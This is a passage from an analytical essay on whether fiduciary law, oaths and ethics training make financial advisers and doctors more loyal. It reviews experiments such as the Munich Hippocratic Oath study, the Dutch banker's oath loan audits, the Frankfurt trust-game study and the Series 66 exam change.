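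Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, tested whether trust matters more when enforcement is weak or when it is strong. They ran labor markets with seven employers and ten workers for 15 rounds. Employers promised a wage and asked for a level of effort, and workers were free to put in as little as they liked. To create high or low trust, the researchers first showed employers real choices by either trustworthy or untrustworthy workers from earlier sessions.

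With weak enforcement, employers could break their wage promises, and mostly did. Workers soon stopped believing them and put in little effort, however trusting the employers had been at the start. With medium enforcement, employers had to pay what they promised. Trusting employers offered higher wages, and some workers responded with more effort, but too few did to cover the cost of the higher wages, and employers gradually cut them.

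With strong enforcement, employers could also recognize workers they had met before. Trusting employers now offered high wages, found out which workers responded, and kept making them good offers. Employers who began with low trust never tried this, and kept paying low wages and getting low effort. The difference persisted for most of the experiment, though it shrank near the end. Trust and enforcement were therefore complements, meaning that each did much more good when the other was present.

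This is good evidence that enforcement need not drive out trust. It is weaker evidence about penalties for disloyal fiduciaries, because no version of the experiment penalized workers for low effort. The employer made the binding promise, and the workers had reason to work hard because they might get a better offer later. As in the theory of Bohnet and colleagues, honest people did well where others could find and reward them. Disclosure of past misconduct might help clients find and reward honest advisers, but a higher fine would not.

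### DeMott's case for crowding in

DeMott expects fiduciary law to crowd loyalty in and thinks most of the worry about crowding out doesn't apply to it, partly because people choose to become trustees or advisers and accept the duties of the role. DeMott contrasts this with a general legal duty to rescue strangers, which most American states don't impose. Defenders of having no such duty argue that imposing one could discourage people who would otherwise help out of kindness.

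This point about the structure of the law is correct, but choosing a role doesn't guarantee that a penalty will leave a person's motives unchanged. The parents in Haifa had also chosen their day-care center and signed a contract with it.

DeMott argues that beneficiaries "have to trust" fiduciaries whom they can't closely supervise, so they need the law's protection. DeMott also questions the assumption that the motives a law displaces are benevolent, since a duty may displace an adviser's greed as easily as kindness. These are strong reasons to have a legal duty, but they don't show that it makes anyone more loyal at heart. A client's dependence could even make a dishonest adviser bolder.

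DeMott's point about the moral language of fiduciary law comes closest to explaining how crowding in would work. DeMott draws on Bruno Frey's research, which suggests that an outside rule strengthens people's own motives when they see it as supporting those motives. Yuval Feldman and Henry Smith add that moral language works especially well on people who have already internalized moral norms. By comparison, the day-care centers' notice gave the closing time and the amount of the fine but did not mention the teachers who had to stay late.

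Fiduciary remedies are also less like prices than the fine in Haifa was. A court can order disloyal fiduciaries to give up their profits even if the client has lost nothing, so they can't openly pay for the right to be disloyal. It's reasonable to infer that this remedy carries more moral weight than a fee on a monthly bill, but the research on moral language that DeMott cites did not measure whether trustees or advisers became more loyal after hearing a judge condemn someone else.

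DeMott's evidence from working advisers is a study of brokers who sold annuities in American states with different rules. Clients got better products where state law treated brokers as fiduciaries. DeMott acknowledges that the study doesn't show why, and that the duty may or may not have reinforced the brokers' own motives. Firms might have trained their brokers differently, or the brokers might have feared being sued.

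For trustees, DeMott relies on the example of a father who leaves money in trust to support his widow for life and names their child as trustee. The child will inherit whatever remains, so every dollar paid to the widow reduces that inheritance. DeMott suggests that the duty of loyalty can "stiffen a trustee's spine" by reminding the child that the money is not simply a gift, but doubts that researchers could measure the effect. The experiment by Rietz and colleagues suggests that the father should avoid writing a low minimum payment into the trust, because the child might then pay the widow exactly that.

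## Medical students reminded of the Hippocratic Oath

Researchers have come close to measuring the strengthened resolve that DeMott describes. They reminded some medical students of a professional duty, then let all the students, reminded or not, choose between money for themselves and money for someone else.

Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2014), in *Professional norms and physician behavior*, recruited 132 medical students at two Munich universities for a 15-minute online experiment. The students first answered 28 questions about their background and career plans. A random third of them, 37 in the end, then saw one more question, about how important the Hippocratic Oath should be for doctors today. It quoted the Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the oath written in 1948 in response to the medical crimes of Nazi Germany. The declaration includes the promise that "the health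 and life of my patient will be my first consideration".

### Giving up tokens

Every student then played twelve games. In each one, a "decider" chose how many units of a good, x, to provide, from 0 to 10. This affected the decider, one receiver and three "payers", whose payoffs in tokens worth €0.50 were:

Decider: 15 + ax

Receiver: 5 + bx

Each payer: 15 − cx

The values of a, b and c changed from game to game. Each student's receiver was another student, Amnesty International or a children's hospice in Munich.

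The first four were dictator games, in which each unit cost the decider one token (a = −1) and cost the payers nothing (c = 0). In the first game, the receiver gained two tokens per unit (b = 2), so a decider who chose 4 units kept 11 tokens and raised the receiver's total from 5 to 13. In the fourth game, the receiver gained half a token per unit (b = 0.5), so the same choice raised the receiver's total from 5 to 7.

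| Receiver's gain per token given up | Tokens given up without the oath | Tokens given up after reading the oath |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.07 | 5.08 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 5.11 |
| 0.9 | 2.81 | 4.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 4.49 |

On average, students who had read the oath gave up 4.8 tokens and the others 3.3. Part of that gap was due to chance, because students were more generous to charities, and 27 of the 37 who read the oath had a charity as their receiver, compared with 56 of the other 95. When Kesternich and colleagues adjusted for the type of receiver, the effect of the oath was 1.3 tokens, or about 65 cents. With so few students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of a token to nearly two and a half.

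### What the reminder can and cannot explain

Fear of punishment can't explain the difference, because a student who kept everything faced no penalty. Concern for reputation doesn't obviously explain it either, because the survey company kept names separate from choices and told the students so before they started. The game instructions didn't mention doctors or patients. Students were randomly assigned to see the oath or not, which rules out self-selection.

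Coordination can't explain this result either, because these were dictator games. The oath changed how people played, which the labels in Dreber and colleagues' dictator games did not. An oath describes how to treat someone who depends on you, whereas a name like "Community Game" only hints at what the other players may be like. The students had also chosen the profession whose oath they were reading, so the norm was already partly their own, as *osotua* already was for the Maasai men in Cronk's experiment.

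It's less clear that the students were responding to the oath itself. The comparison group read no moral text, so a paragraph about kindness might have worked as well. Some students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. A student who has just told a researcher that the oath matters a great deal may feel awkward about keeping all the money, even anonymously.

The students also sacrificed very little. Only one of the twelve games counted for payment, and only one student in each group of four or five became the decider, so each token given up cost a student about one cent on average. The adviser who recommends the cheap fund gives up $80 for certain.

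The effect may have lasted less than fifteen minutes. Students who had read the oath provided more in all twelve games, but in the last three the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Kesternich and colleagues suspect that the reminder was wearing off, but those games also had different payoffs, which could explain the smaller difference.

BioEdge's *Medical oaths less of a moral compass for doctors* reports a 2009 survey of 1,032 practicing doctors, almost 80 percent of whom had taken part in an oath ceremony years earlier at medical school. Only 26 percent said that the oath had significantly influenced their practice. People are poor judges of what influences them, but the figure gives no reason to expect a single ceremony to influence doctors throughout their careers.

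The evidence from medical practice is mixed. Kesternich and colleagues cite Currie and MacLeod's 2008 study of births, which found that doctors performed fewer unnecessary and harmful procedures after legal reforms tied their malpractice risk more closely to their own actions. The oath had apparently not prevented those extra procedures before the reforms. But Kolstad (2013), whom they also cite, found that doctors would give up some profit to provide better care.

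### Who pays for loyalty

In the other eight games the payers bore the cost, much as taxpayers or members of an insurance plan do when a doctor orders a treatment. In the ninth game, each unit earned the decider 1 token and the receiver 0.3, and cost each of the three payers 1 token. Students who hadn't read the oath provided 4.1 units on average, and those who had read it provided 6.1. The two extra units gave the receiver about 0.6 tokens and took almost 6 from the payers.

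Across all eight games, students who had read the oath provided about 25 percent more. Kesternich and colleagues conclude that the professional norm benefits the receiver and harms the payers. This is unsurprising, because the oath puts the patient first and never mentions what treatment costs or who pays. The World Medical Association acknowledges in its ethics manual that the Hippocratic tradition "has little guidance to offer with regard to relationships with society".

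The conclusion needs some care, because in six of these eight games, including all five with a statistically significant effect, the decider also earned more by providing more. In the two games where the decider gained nothing by providing more, students who had read the oath provided 0.7 units more, which could be chance. Simple greed is an unlikely explanation, since reading the oath made students give up more of their own money in the dictator games. But the oath may have given some of them a respectable reason to take money they wanted anyway. A doctor paid for every scan is in much the same position, because wanting to check everything and wanting the fee both lead to another scan.

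The students who read the oath also seemed less concerned about waste. In the dictator games, students who hadn't read it gave much less when little of their sacrifice reached the receiver, and the gap between the two groups grew from 25 percent in the first game to 81 percent in the fourth. This pattern is only suggestive, because it was borderline significant in one statistical test and not significant in the other.

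Real prescriptions show a similar neglect of third-party payers. *The formation of physician altruism* (Attema, Galizzi and colleagues, 2021) cites Lundin's study of seven drugs sold at two Swedish pharmacies in 1992 and 1993. Doctors were more likely to prescribe the branded version instead of the generic when insurance covered more of the price. They apparently cared more about the patient's bill than the insurer's.

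Fiduciary law creates the same risk. A trustee must try to get the best result for the beneficiary, which may leave a tenant or a rival buyer worse off. Other laws limit what the trustee may do to them, but the duty of loyalty gives the trustee no reason to care about them. A stronger sense of loyalty is therefore good for the beneficiary but not necessarily for everyone.

### Altruism over the years of medical school

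If a reminder's effect lasts only minutes, years of training might do more. Attema and colleagues tested this with 733 medical students in Cologne, from newcomers in their first week to sixth-year students working in hospitals. Each student played a doctor and chose between two treatments for each of 30 imaginary patients. One treatment always paid the student more, and the other always did more for the patient. For one patient, the student could take €3 and give the patient €15, or take €15 and give the patient €3. Each student was paid for one of the 30 choices. The patient's share from that choice went to a charity, and together these shares paid for 228 cataract operations.

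The researchers also gave the task to 145 students of other subjects.

| Stage of study | Medical students' choices that favored the patient | Other students' choices that favored the patient | Medical students who never favored the patient | Invited medical students who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 66% | 51% | 3% | 43% |
| Years 1–2 | 54% | 35% | 3% | 23% |
| Years 3–5 | 46% | 37% | 16% | 11% |
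| Year 6 (or later, for other students) | 52% | 32% | 14% | 4% |

Medical students were most generous before they had attended any classes. Attema and colleagues suggest that their generosity then declined because they became disillusioned, and that students in the middle years may come to see patients as abstract "learning objects". Daily work with real patients in the sixth year might revive the students' earlier ideals.

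The drop after the first week is large and statistically significant, but the recovery in the sixth year could easily be due to chance, since the difference is only between 46 and 52 percent. Only 4 percent of the invited sixth-year students took part, and they may have been unusually generous or unusually short of money. The experiment also compared different people at each stage, so some of the differences may have existed when they enrolled.

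Medical school may not have caused the decline, because the other students became less generous too. The gap between medical students and the rest was 15 percentage points in the first week and 20 in the sixth year. These gaps are imprecise, because some comparison groups had only two or three dozen students, but they give little reason to think that medical training in particular reduces loyalty. Students of any subject may be most idealistic in their first week.

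Newer studies don't settle the question either. Carrard and colleagues (2025) surveyed medical students in Lausanne once a year for four years and found that their empathy rose, contrary to a widespread belief that students lose it during medical school. Empathy differs from willingness to give up money, so both findings could be right. Fedele, Tonin and Wiesen (2025), in *Self-Selection into Health Professions*, write that medical school appears to do little to nurture altruism. They cite a new experiment by several of the Cologne researchers that follows the same students over time, which is a much better way to separate the effect of training from differences between year groups.

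### Loyal before they arrive

The 15-point gap in the first week can't come from medical training, because the students hadn't had any. Heike Hennig-Schmidt and Daniel Wiesen reported a similar gap in 2014, in an experiment that Attema and colleagues cite. They had 42 medical students and 44 others decide how much care to give imaginary patients. Some earned a fee for each service, which rewards too much treatment, and others a fixed sum per patient, which rewards too little. Under both systems, the medical students gave up more of their own profit for the patient than the others did. Payment still influenced them, however. The Incidental Economist's *Physicians care about patients and money ctd*, which describes the same design, reports that players responded to patients' needs but still provided systematically less care for a fixed sum than for fees.

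Fedele and colleagues studied people who had not yet been admitted to medical school, comparing 290 applicants in Italy and Austria with 489 school leavers who had other plans. Each person decided how much of €100 to give to the medical charity Doctors Without Borders. The applicants gave €72 on average and the others €47. Only the applicants had a chance of playing for real money, which usually makes people give less, so the true difference may be larger. Outside the experiment, more of the applicants had volunteered in the past year (49 percent, compared with 31), but fewer said they had given money to charity or donated blood.

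By contrast, *Social preferences of future physicians* (Li, Dow and Kariv, 2017) found American medical students substantially less altruistic than the average American, and students at top-ranked medical schools no different from elite law students. The students in that experiment decided how to share money with an anonymous stranger, with no medical context, whereas the Cologne students divided money with a "patient" and their choices helped pay for someone's eye surgery.

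In *Economics of Healthcare Provider Altruism*, Galizzi, Godager and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of altruism: a general willingness to depart from self-interest, and a concern for the patient within the doctor–patient relationship. The distinction fits the Cologne results well, because the medical students there scored about the same as other students on a questionnaire about general altruism but favored the patient much more often. It fits the applicants less well, because they also gave more than their peers to the World Wide Fund for Nature (€64 compared with €44).

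Fiduciary law requires something like a concern tied to the role, since an adviser can be loyal to a client without being a generous person. Such a concern would also help explain why a few lines of an oath affected the Munich students, who had already decided to become doctors. Kesternich and colleagues think the Hippocratic Oath might affect other groups less, but their experiment included nobody from outside medicine.

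## Dutch bankers reminded of their oath

An oath is harder to keep in a bank than it was in the Munich experiment, because bank employees have sales targets to meet and managers to please, and many customers can't judge what they are told. The Netherlands is a good place to see whether an oath makes any difference in banking, because Dutch law has required every bank employee to take one since 2015.

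### The oath and its disciplinary body

The oath was a response to the financial crisis. The share of Dutch consumers who trusted financial institutions fell from 53 percent in 2009 to 26 percent in 2014, according to *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024). Senior executives and supervisory board members had to take the oath from 2013, and the law later extended it to all bank staff.

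Employees promise to work ethically and with care, obey the rules, keep confidences and balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society. In striking that balance, they promise to "make the customer's interests central". This is weaker than a trustee's duty of loyalty, since a trustee isn't allowed to weigh the beneficiary's interests against those of shareholders. But an employee who took the promise seriously wouldn't sell customers things they don't need.

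Loonen and Rutgers (2016) point out in *Swearing to be a Good Banker* that the government had no empirical study suggesting the oath would work. They questioned 800 bankers and found that trust in the oath did not seem very high, according to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). Loonen told a radio station, "The banker has no idea what he is getting involved in." The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had warned that swearing in such a large and varied group could make the oath routine.

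Unlike the Hippocratic Oath in the Munich experiment, the banker's oath is backed by penalties. A foundation, Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, investigates reports of misconduct and can bring cases before a disciplinary committee. The committee can issue a reprimand, order training at the employee's expense, impose a fine of up to €25,000 or ban someone from the sector for up to three years, according to *Tussen eed en tucht* (2021), a report by the Dutch banks' trade association, NVB.

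Few employees ever face the committee. In an evaluation commissioned by the foundation's own board, Herregodts and colleagues counted 1,296 reports between 2015 and 2023. There were about 69,000 Dutch bank employees, so the chance of being reported in a given year was roughly one in 400. The committee issued 214 rulings in that time, 76 of them in linked cases about copying customers' signatures. Most of the other rulings ended in a temporary ban. The largest group involved employees who had looked at customers' accounts for no business reason.

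Hardly any of the cases involved bad advice. The chair told the evaluators that the committee almost never had to decide whether an employee had put the bank's interests ahead of a customer's. About 95 percent of the complaints that reached the committee began with a report from a bank, and a bank has little reason to report an adviser for selling too many of its loans.

### Asking for an unnecessary loan

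Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested whether reminding bankers of their oath changed the advice they gave customers. They sent 51 professional auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large banks between August 2019 and March 2020. Each auditor asked about borrowing €8,000 for a car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings that they had no particular plans for.

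The customer didn't need the loan. A Dutch institute for household finance recommended that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, which left €8,200 for the car. Borrowing would have meant paying fees and a higher interest rate than the savings earned. Dutch rules had banned commissions for advisers since 2013, but selling a loan could still help an adviser meet a target or win a promotion.

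Weitzel and Kirchler randomly assigned each branch to one of three versions of the visit. In the first, the auditor went straight to the request. In the second, the auditor first mentioned having heard that bank employees take an oath, and asked, "What is actually the purpose of the oath?" In the third, the auditor complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests. After each visit, the auditors rated how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and how strongly the adviser had recommended using savings, each from 0 to 6.

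| What the customer asked about first | Advisers who favored the loan | Advisers who favored neither | Advisers who favored using savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 of 67 (46.3%) | 3 | 33 |
| Clients' interests | 24 of 67 (35.8%) | 8 | 35 |
| The oath | 20 of 67 (29.9%) | 12 | 35 |

The question about the oath reduced the share of advisers who favored the loan by about 16 percentage points. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The question about clients' interests produced a smaller drop, which could be due to chance.

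Weitzel and Kirchler infer that the oath does more than bring customers' interests to mind. The evidence for this is thin, because the number of advisers who favored the loan differed by only four between those asked about the oath and those asked about customers' interests. Reminding advisers of the oath clearly worked better than giving no reminder, but it may not have worked better than asking about customers' interests.

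When the customer first asked about the oath, 11 fewer advisers favored the loan than when the customer asked nothing first, but only two more favored using savings. Nine more were neutral. A neutral adviser gives some protection to a customer who might otherwise have been talked into borrowing, but a customer who gets no advice still has to work out that the loan is a bad idea. In terms of fiduciary duties, the question seems to have made advisers less disloyal but not much more helpful.

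The auditors also knew which question they had asked. They had not been told the study's purpose, but asking about an oath might have made the same advice sound a little more balanced to them.

### What the experts expected

Before the results were known, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch policy experts to predict them. The experts worked at places such as the central bank, the financial markets regulator and the finance ministry. Weitzel and Kirchler also put the same questions to a representative sample of 502 working people. Participants in both groups could earn €25 for an accurate answer.

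The table compares their predictions with the auditors' average ratings. Each figure is the strength of the recommendation to borrow minus that of the recommendation to use savings, so a positive number means advisers favored the loan.

| | Customer asked nothing first | Customer asked about clients' interests | Customer asked about the oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual visits | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.55 |
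| Experts' prediction | 0.77 | −0.68 | −0.75 |
| Public's prediction | −0.36 | −0.55 | −0.93 |

The experts expected advisers to behave worse without a reminder than they did, and to improve much more with one. They predicted that the reminder of the oath would move the average by about 1.5 points, but it moved by 0.2, too little to distinguish from no change. The public's predictions were closer on both counts. Weitzel and Kirchler speculate that regulators may want to believe that their measures work and that bankers behave badly without them.

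Weitzel and Kirchler also write that experts predicted loan-first advice in 63 percent of visits, compared with the actual 46 percent. But the 63 percent is the share of experts who thought advisers would lean toward the loan on average. An expert who expected a slight lean counts the same as one who expected every adviser to push the loan, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

### Conscience, complaints or an alert customer

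The question about the oath could have worked through any of three terms in the condition for a profitable breach, G > p × D + m. It might have raised m by appealing to the adviser's conscience or reminding them of a promise. It might have raised p, because a customer who knows about the oath may also know where to complain. Or it might have lowered G, because an informed customer is less likely to take the loan, so the sales pitch may be a waste of time.

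Advisers were unlikely to face formal discipline, but many may not have known that. In a survey of 763 bank employees by Herregodts and colleagues, only half said they knew what the disciplinary system involved, and 74 percent were unfamiliar with its rulings. The banks chose which departments to survey, so these figures are only a rough guide. Advisers who know so little could easily overestimate the risk of discipline. A complaint to the branch manager would also be unpleasant, even if it never reached the committee.

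Some evidence suggests that alert customers get better advice. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an audit study by Oehler and Kohlert (2009) in which auditors who seemed more financially sophisticated got better advice. But when Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals to rate the two kinds of customer for financial literacy, the professionals gave 5.2 out of 10 to the one who asked about the oath and 5.5 to the one who asked about clients' interests. So asking about the oath doesn't seem to make a customer look especially knowledgeable.

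The same professionals disagreed about why the oath question would work. About 30 percent chose the risk of a complaint, 25 percent a sense of moral obligation, 22 percent a reminder to act in the customer's interest, and 20 percent the customer's financial literacy. They were guessing at other people's motives. The question may also simply have surprised advisers. Auditors rated advisers' surprise at 4.0 out of 6 for the oath question and 2.9 for the question about clients' interests.

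Extra visits could distinguish between these explanations. One group of customers could mention that they had once filed a complaint against a bank, without bringing up the oath. Another could mention the household finance institute's online calculator, to show that they knew how much to keep in reserve. If either remark reduced loan-first advice as much as mentioning the oath did, there would be less reason to think the oath worked through the adviser's conscience.

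In a better test, banks would show the oath to a random selection of advisers in the morning and send in customers who never mention it. This would rule out the possibility that advisers gave better advice because a customer seemed likely to complain or hard to fool. Some advisers might still take the message as a sign that management was watching, so another group should see a notice about the disciplinary committee instead. Researchers could also repeat the original study in Australia, where bankers have an oath without disciplinary enforcement.

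None of this would show what taking the oath does, because every adviser in the study had already been required to take it. Advisers who had never sworn an oath might have been just as embarrassed by a question about ethics. Belgium may offer a better comparison, because its oath applied first to executives and was due to reach other employees from 15 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian bankers must now take integrity oath*.

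### Ethics training that changed nothing

Ethics training may not change advisers' behavior, even if a question from a customer can. For a doctoral thesis published in 2018, which Weitzel and Kirchler describe, Job Harms ran an ethics training program in a Dutch bank and then sent in auditors with a similar story about a loan. The auditors received a good deal of unethical advice, and the training had no detectable effect on it.

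The most likely reason for the difference is timing. The reminder of the oath came minutes before the adviser had to choose, as it did in the Munich experiment. The effect of training has to last until the next customer with savings arrives, when the adviser may be thinking about the month's sales target. The customer who asked the question also had money at stake and was there for the recommendation, while a trainer would be gone by then.

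The contrast is much more consistent with a reminder that wears off than with bankers internalizing a norm once someone explains it to them. This training program failed, but a longer or better one might work.

### When thinking about the job makes bankers cheat

Reminding bankers of their profession can also make them less honest. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank for an anonymous online experiment. Some first answered questions about their job at the bank, and the others about their leisure, such as how much television they watched.

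All of them then tossed a coin ten times and reported the results, which nobody could check. They knew in advance which side would earn them $20 on each toss, so they could claim up to $200. To be paid, they had to report winning at least as much as a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial.

Honest players should win about 50 percent of the time. Players who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, while those who had answered questions about their job reported winning 58.2 percent. If the second group really lost half of their tosses, they reported roughly 16 percent of those losses as wins (8.2 out of every 50).

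Cohn and colleagues found no such increase among 133 employees in other industries who were asked about their own jobs, or among 222 students who were asked about banking. They concluded that the bank's business culture favored dishonesty. The bankers who had been thinking about work also agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success.

The result came from a single bank, and with so few people, the gap of 6.6 percentage points was only moderately strong evidence. The payment rule also made the task a contest. Bankers who had been thinking about work may have become more competitive or expected others to inflate their scores, without caring less about honesty in general.

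In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with larger groups of bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. They found some cheating, but thinking about work did not significantly increase it. They suggested that banks differ in their cultures, and that the earlier result should not be applied to the whole industry.

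Cohn and colleagues replied in *Selective participation may undermine replication attempts* (2019) that many of the banks Rahwan and colleagues approached had refused to take part, and that a bank that suspects it has a problem has good reason to refuse. They have a fair point that the later study doesn't prove bankers in general are unaffected. But the original bank had also agreed to take part, so nobody knows how typical it was either. The 2014 result may be right about that bank, or it may have been partly luck.

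If both sets of results are right, reminding people of their role brings out whatever that role means in their workplace. Questions about a bank job may remind bankers of bonuses and competition in one office and of careful service in another. A question about the oath is narrower because it refers to a promise about customers. Cohn and colleagues mentioned a professional oath as one way to change the norms that bankers associate with their work.

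The word "fiduciary" may also remind advisers to find clients cheaper funds in a firm where managers praise those who do, but in a firm that promotes whoever sells the most, advisers may have learned to think of it as a form that clients sign. The bank studies support this only loosely, because they involved different banks and different temptations. A direct test would take employees of one bank, remind some of their job and others of their oath, then give them all the same chance to profit at a customer's expense.

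## Whether finance attracts less trustworthy people or can train them

Everyone in the Dutch and international bank studies had already chosen to work in a bank and been hired by one. If bankers treat customers worse than other people would, the reason may be selection, because finance appeals to selfish people, firms prefer to hire them, or decent employees leave. It may also be socialization, in which the work changes people. Lawmakers who want more loyal advisers need to know which it is, because changing what advisers learn won't help much if the problem is who becomes an adviser.

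### How departures can look like corruption

Suppose a firm hires 100 advisers. Half are loyal to their clients and recommend the cheap fund, the other half sell the commission fund, and none of them ever changes how they treat clients. The loyal advisers earn less, so they leave faster. Every five years the firm loses 60 percent of them, but only 20 percent of the others.

| Years since hiring | Loyal advisers left in the firm | Commission sellers left in the firm | Share who are loyal |
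|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 10 | 8 | 32 | 20% |

A researcher who compared newcomers with ten-year veterans would find that 50 percent of the newcomers and 20 percent of the veterans were loyal, and might well conclude that the firm corrupts its staff. If the commission sellers left faster instead, the loyal share would rise over time, and an ethics course could appear to work even if it changed nobody's behavior. The Cologne study of medical students was open to a similar error.

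Researchers can avoid this mistake by following the same people over time, although people also change for reasons unrelated to their work. They can also study a sudden change in training, as long as it doesn't change who applies.

### Frankfurt students before their first jobs

Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry*, measured how trustworthy students were several years before they started work. In 2013 they asked 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt, Germany's financial center, to rate from 1 to 7 how well they could imagine working in each of 14 industries. The students then played a trust game in which the sender had €8 and any amount sent was tripled, as usual. Each student played both roles, and as receivers they stated how much they would return for every amount they might get. The researchers averaged these answers into a single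 share for each student.

In late 2019 and early 2020, the researchers contacted the students again and learned what first permanent job 221 of them had taken. Of these, 75 had gone into finance.

| Group | Average share returned in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Low interest in finance (1–4) | 24.4% |
| Medium interest (5–6) | 21.5% |
| High interest (7) | 16.6% |
| First job outside finance | 22.7% |
| First job in finance | 14.8% |

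At these rates, a receiver holding €24 would return about €3.60 if headed for finance and about €5.40 if headed elsewhere, both less than the full €8 the sender had passed on. The future finance workers were about as trusting as the others when they played the sender. Differences in age, sex and scores on a reasoning test explained very little of the gap in what the two groups returned.

Some of the students had already worked in finance by 2013, mostly as interns, so the industry might have influenced them before the game. But when Gill and colleagues excluded these students, the gap between future finance workers and the rest grew from 8 to 12 percentage points. A gap of about 7 points remained among students in their first three semesters, who had all taken the same basic courses. Neither finance jobs nor specialized finance courses can easily explain these differences.

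The earlier paper *Trust, Trustworthiness and Selection into the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and Schumacher, 2014) found that students with experience in finance returned about 25 percent less than those without it, but found no sign that more experience lowered the amount further. This fits selection better than gradual corruption, though student internships can't show how ten years in a bank would affect someone.

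The researchers did not repeat the trust game after the students started work, so their results show that the two groups differed beforehand, but not whether finance then widened the gap. Cohn and colleagues could also be right to suggest that a bank's culture can encourage dishonesty.

The 34 students who dropped out of the study are unlikely to have seriously distorted its results. In the online appendix to the published version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, the researchers tried assumptions ranging from all of them going into finance to none. The gap stayed between about 5 and 8 percentage points.

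### Whom financial firms hire

Employers do not appear to have corrected the problem by turning away the least trustworthy applicants. Gill and colleagues looked at the 83 students who had given finance the highest rating in 2013 and whose first jobs they knew. The 46 who got a job in finance had returned 11.7 percent in the trust game, while the 37 who started elsewhere had returned 20.8 percent.

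This shows that the job market did not screen out less trustworthy people, but it doesn't show that recruiters preferred them. Some of the 37 may have lost interest in finance and never applied. Across the whole sample, students who ended up in finance had sent 54 percent of their applications to financial firms, compared with 7.5 percent for the others, so much of the sorting happened when students chose where to apply.

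For the 2014 paper, the researchers also interviewed human resource managers at financial companies in Frankfurt. They cared most about previous experience in finance, and gave trustworthiness much less weight than analytical skill, communication and teamwork. One reason is that those skills are easier to test in an interview than trustworthiness, since an applicant who would keep all €24 has an incentive to claim otherwise.

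Money is probably part of the attraction. The students who went into finance cared more about income and benefits, but did no better on the reasoning test. Gill and colleagues did not find similarly low trustworthiness among those who went into consulting or auditing, although these groups had only 27 and 17 people.

Other occupations attract different kinds of people. Gill and colleagues cite a German study in which police applicants were more trustworthy than high school students of about the same age. They also cite two studies of students' interest in government jobs. In India, students who cheated in a laboratory task were more interested in such jobs, while in Denmark they were less interested. Whether an occupation appeals to honest people seems to depend on what they expect to find in it.

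A fiduciary duty might therefore put off people who want hidden commissions. The Frankfurt study does not test this, because it groups together all kinds of jobs, including many that involve no clients, in banks, funds and insurance companies.

The students also owed the sender nothing. Someone who keeps €24 in a game that permits it may still obey a rule at work, and the researchers did not check how the graduates later treated clients. But they cite research linking behavior in trust games to loan repayment and effort at work, so choices in the game are probably related to behavior outside the laboratory.

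### An exam with less ethics in it

If finance attracts somewhat less trustworthy people, there is more for training to correct. A change in an American licensing exam is some evidence that training can help. Financial representatives in the United States often take the Series 66 exam to qualify as investment advisers, on average after about five years in the industry. *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that the ethics part of the exam concentrates on an adviser's fiduciary duty to investors. The rules part covers topics such as record-keeping, permitted kinds of pay and when advisers may take possession of clients' money.

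Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80 percent of the exam, and technical subjects such as capital market theory made up 20 percent. From January 2010, each made up half. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. They used records of nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017.

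Advisers who had passed the older exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were about one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in a given year than those who had passed the newer one. To use invented numbers, if four in every thousand advisers with the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, three in every thousand with the older exam would.

Because the study compares colleagues, the older exam's advantage can't come from its takers having worked at better firms. It could still come from a change in who took the exam or passed it. Some test takers in an online discussion, *The NEW Series 66 Exam* (2010), wrote that the pass mark rose to 75 when the exam changed. The posts were anonymous, but if they were accurate, the new exam may have selected people differently as well as taught them less ethics. People who passed the older exam had also qualified earlier, so the researchers had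 to adjust for experience.

Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that selection into the qualification does not fully explain the difference. MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019) reports that the exam's content mattered most for the least experienced advisers, and little or not at all for people who had already committed misconduct or had spent several years in the industry. This pattern gives the conclusion some support. It would be expected if ethics training works best before people have formed habits, but a change in who could pass a more technical exam would not obviously produce it.

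The older exam might simply have taught people more rules, so they broke fewer by accident. To test this, the researchers looked separately at fraud, theft and deception, which people know are wrong without studying for an exam. Advisers who had passed the older exam also committed less of this misconduct. Walsh's *Can ethics be taught?* describes the difference as significant and persistent. Better knowledge of the rules therefore probably doesn't fully explain it.

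It's harder to tell whether training works through conscience or self-interest. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make advisers' reputations more valuable to them and raise the "psychological costs" of misconduct. In the condition for a profitable breach, G > p × D + m, a more valuable reputation raises D, the loss from being caught, while the psychological costs raise m. Studying the rules might also make advisers think they are more likely to be caught, which would raise p. Any of these changes could reduce theft.

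The study also measures only misconduct that someone discovered and recorded. An adviser who knows the disclosure rules well may mention the commission in the paperwork and still sell the fund that pays it, leaving the client with little to complain about. Sutherland adds that the study did not assess the quality of advice, which may have improved when the exam gave more weight to technical knowledge. In fiduciary terms, the change in the exam may have improved care but weakened loyalty.

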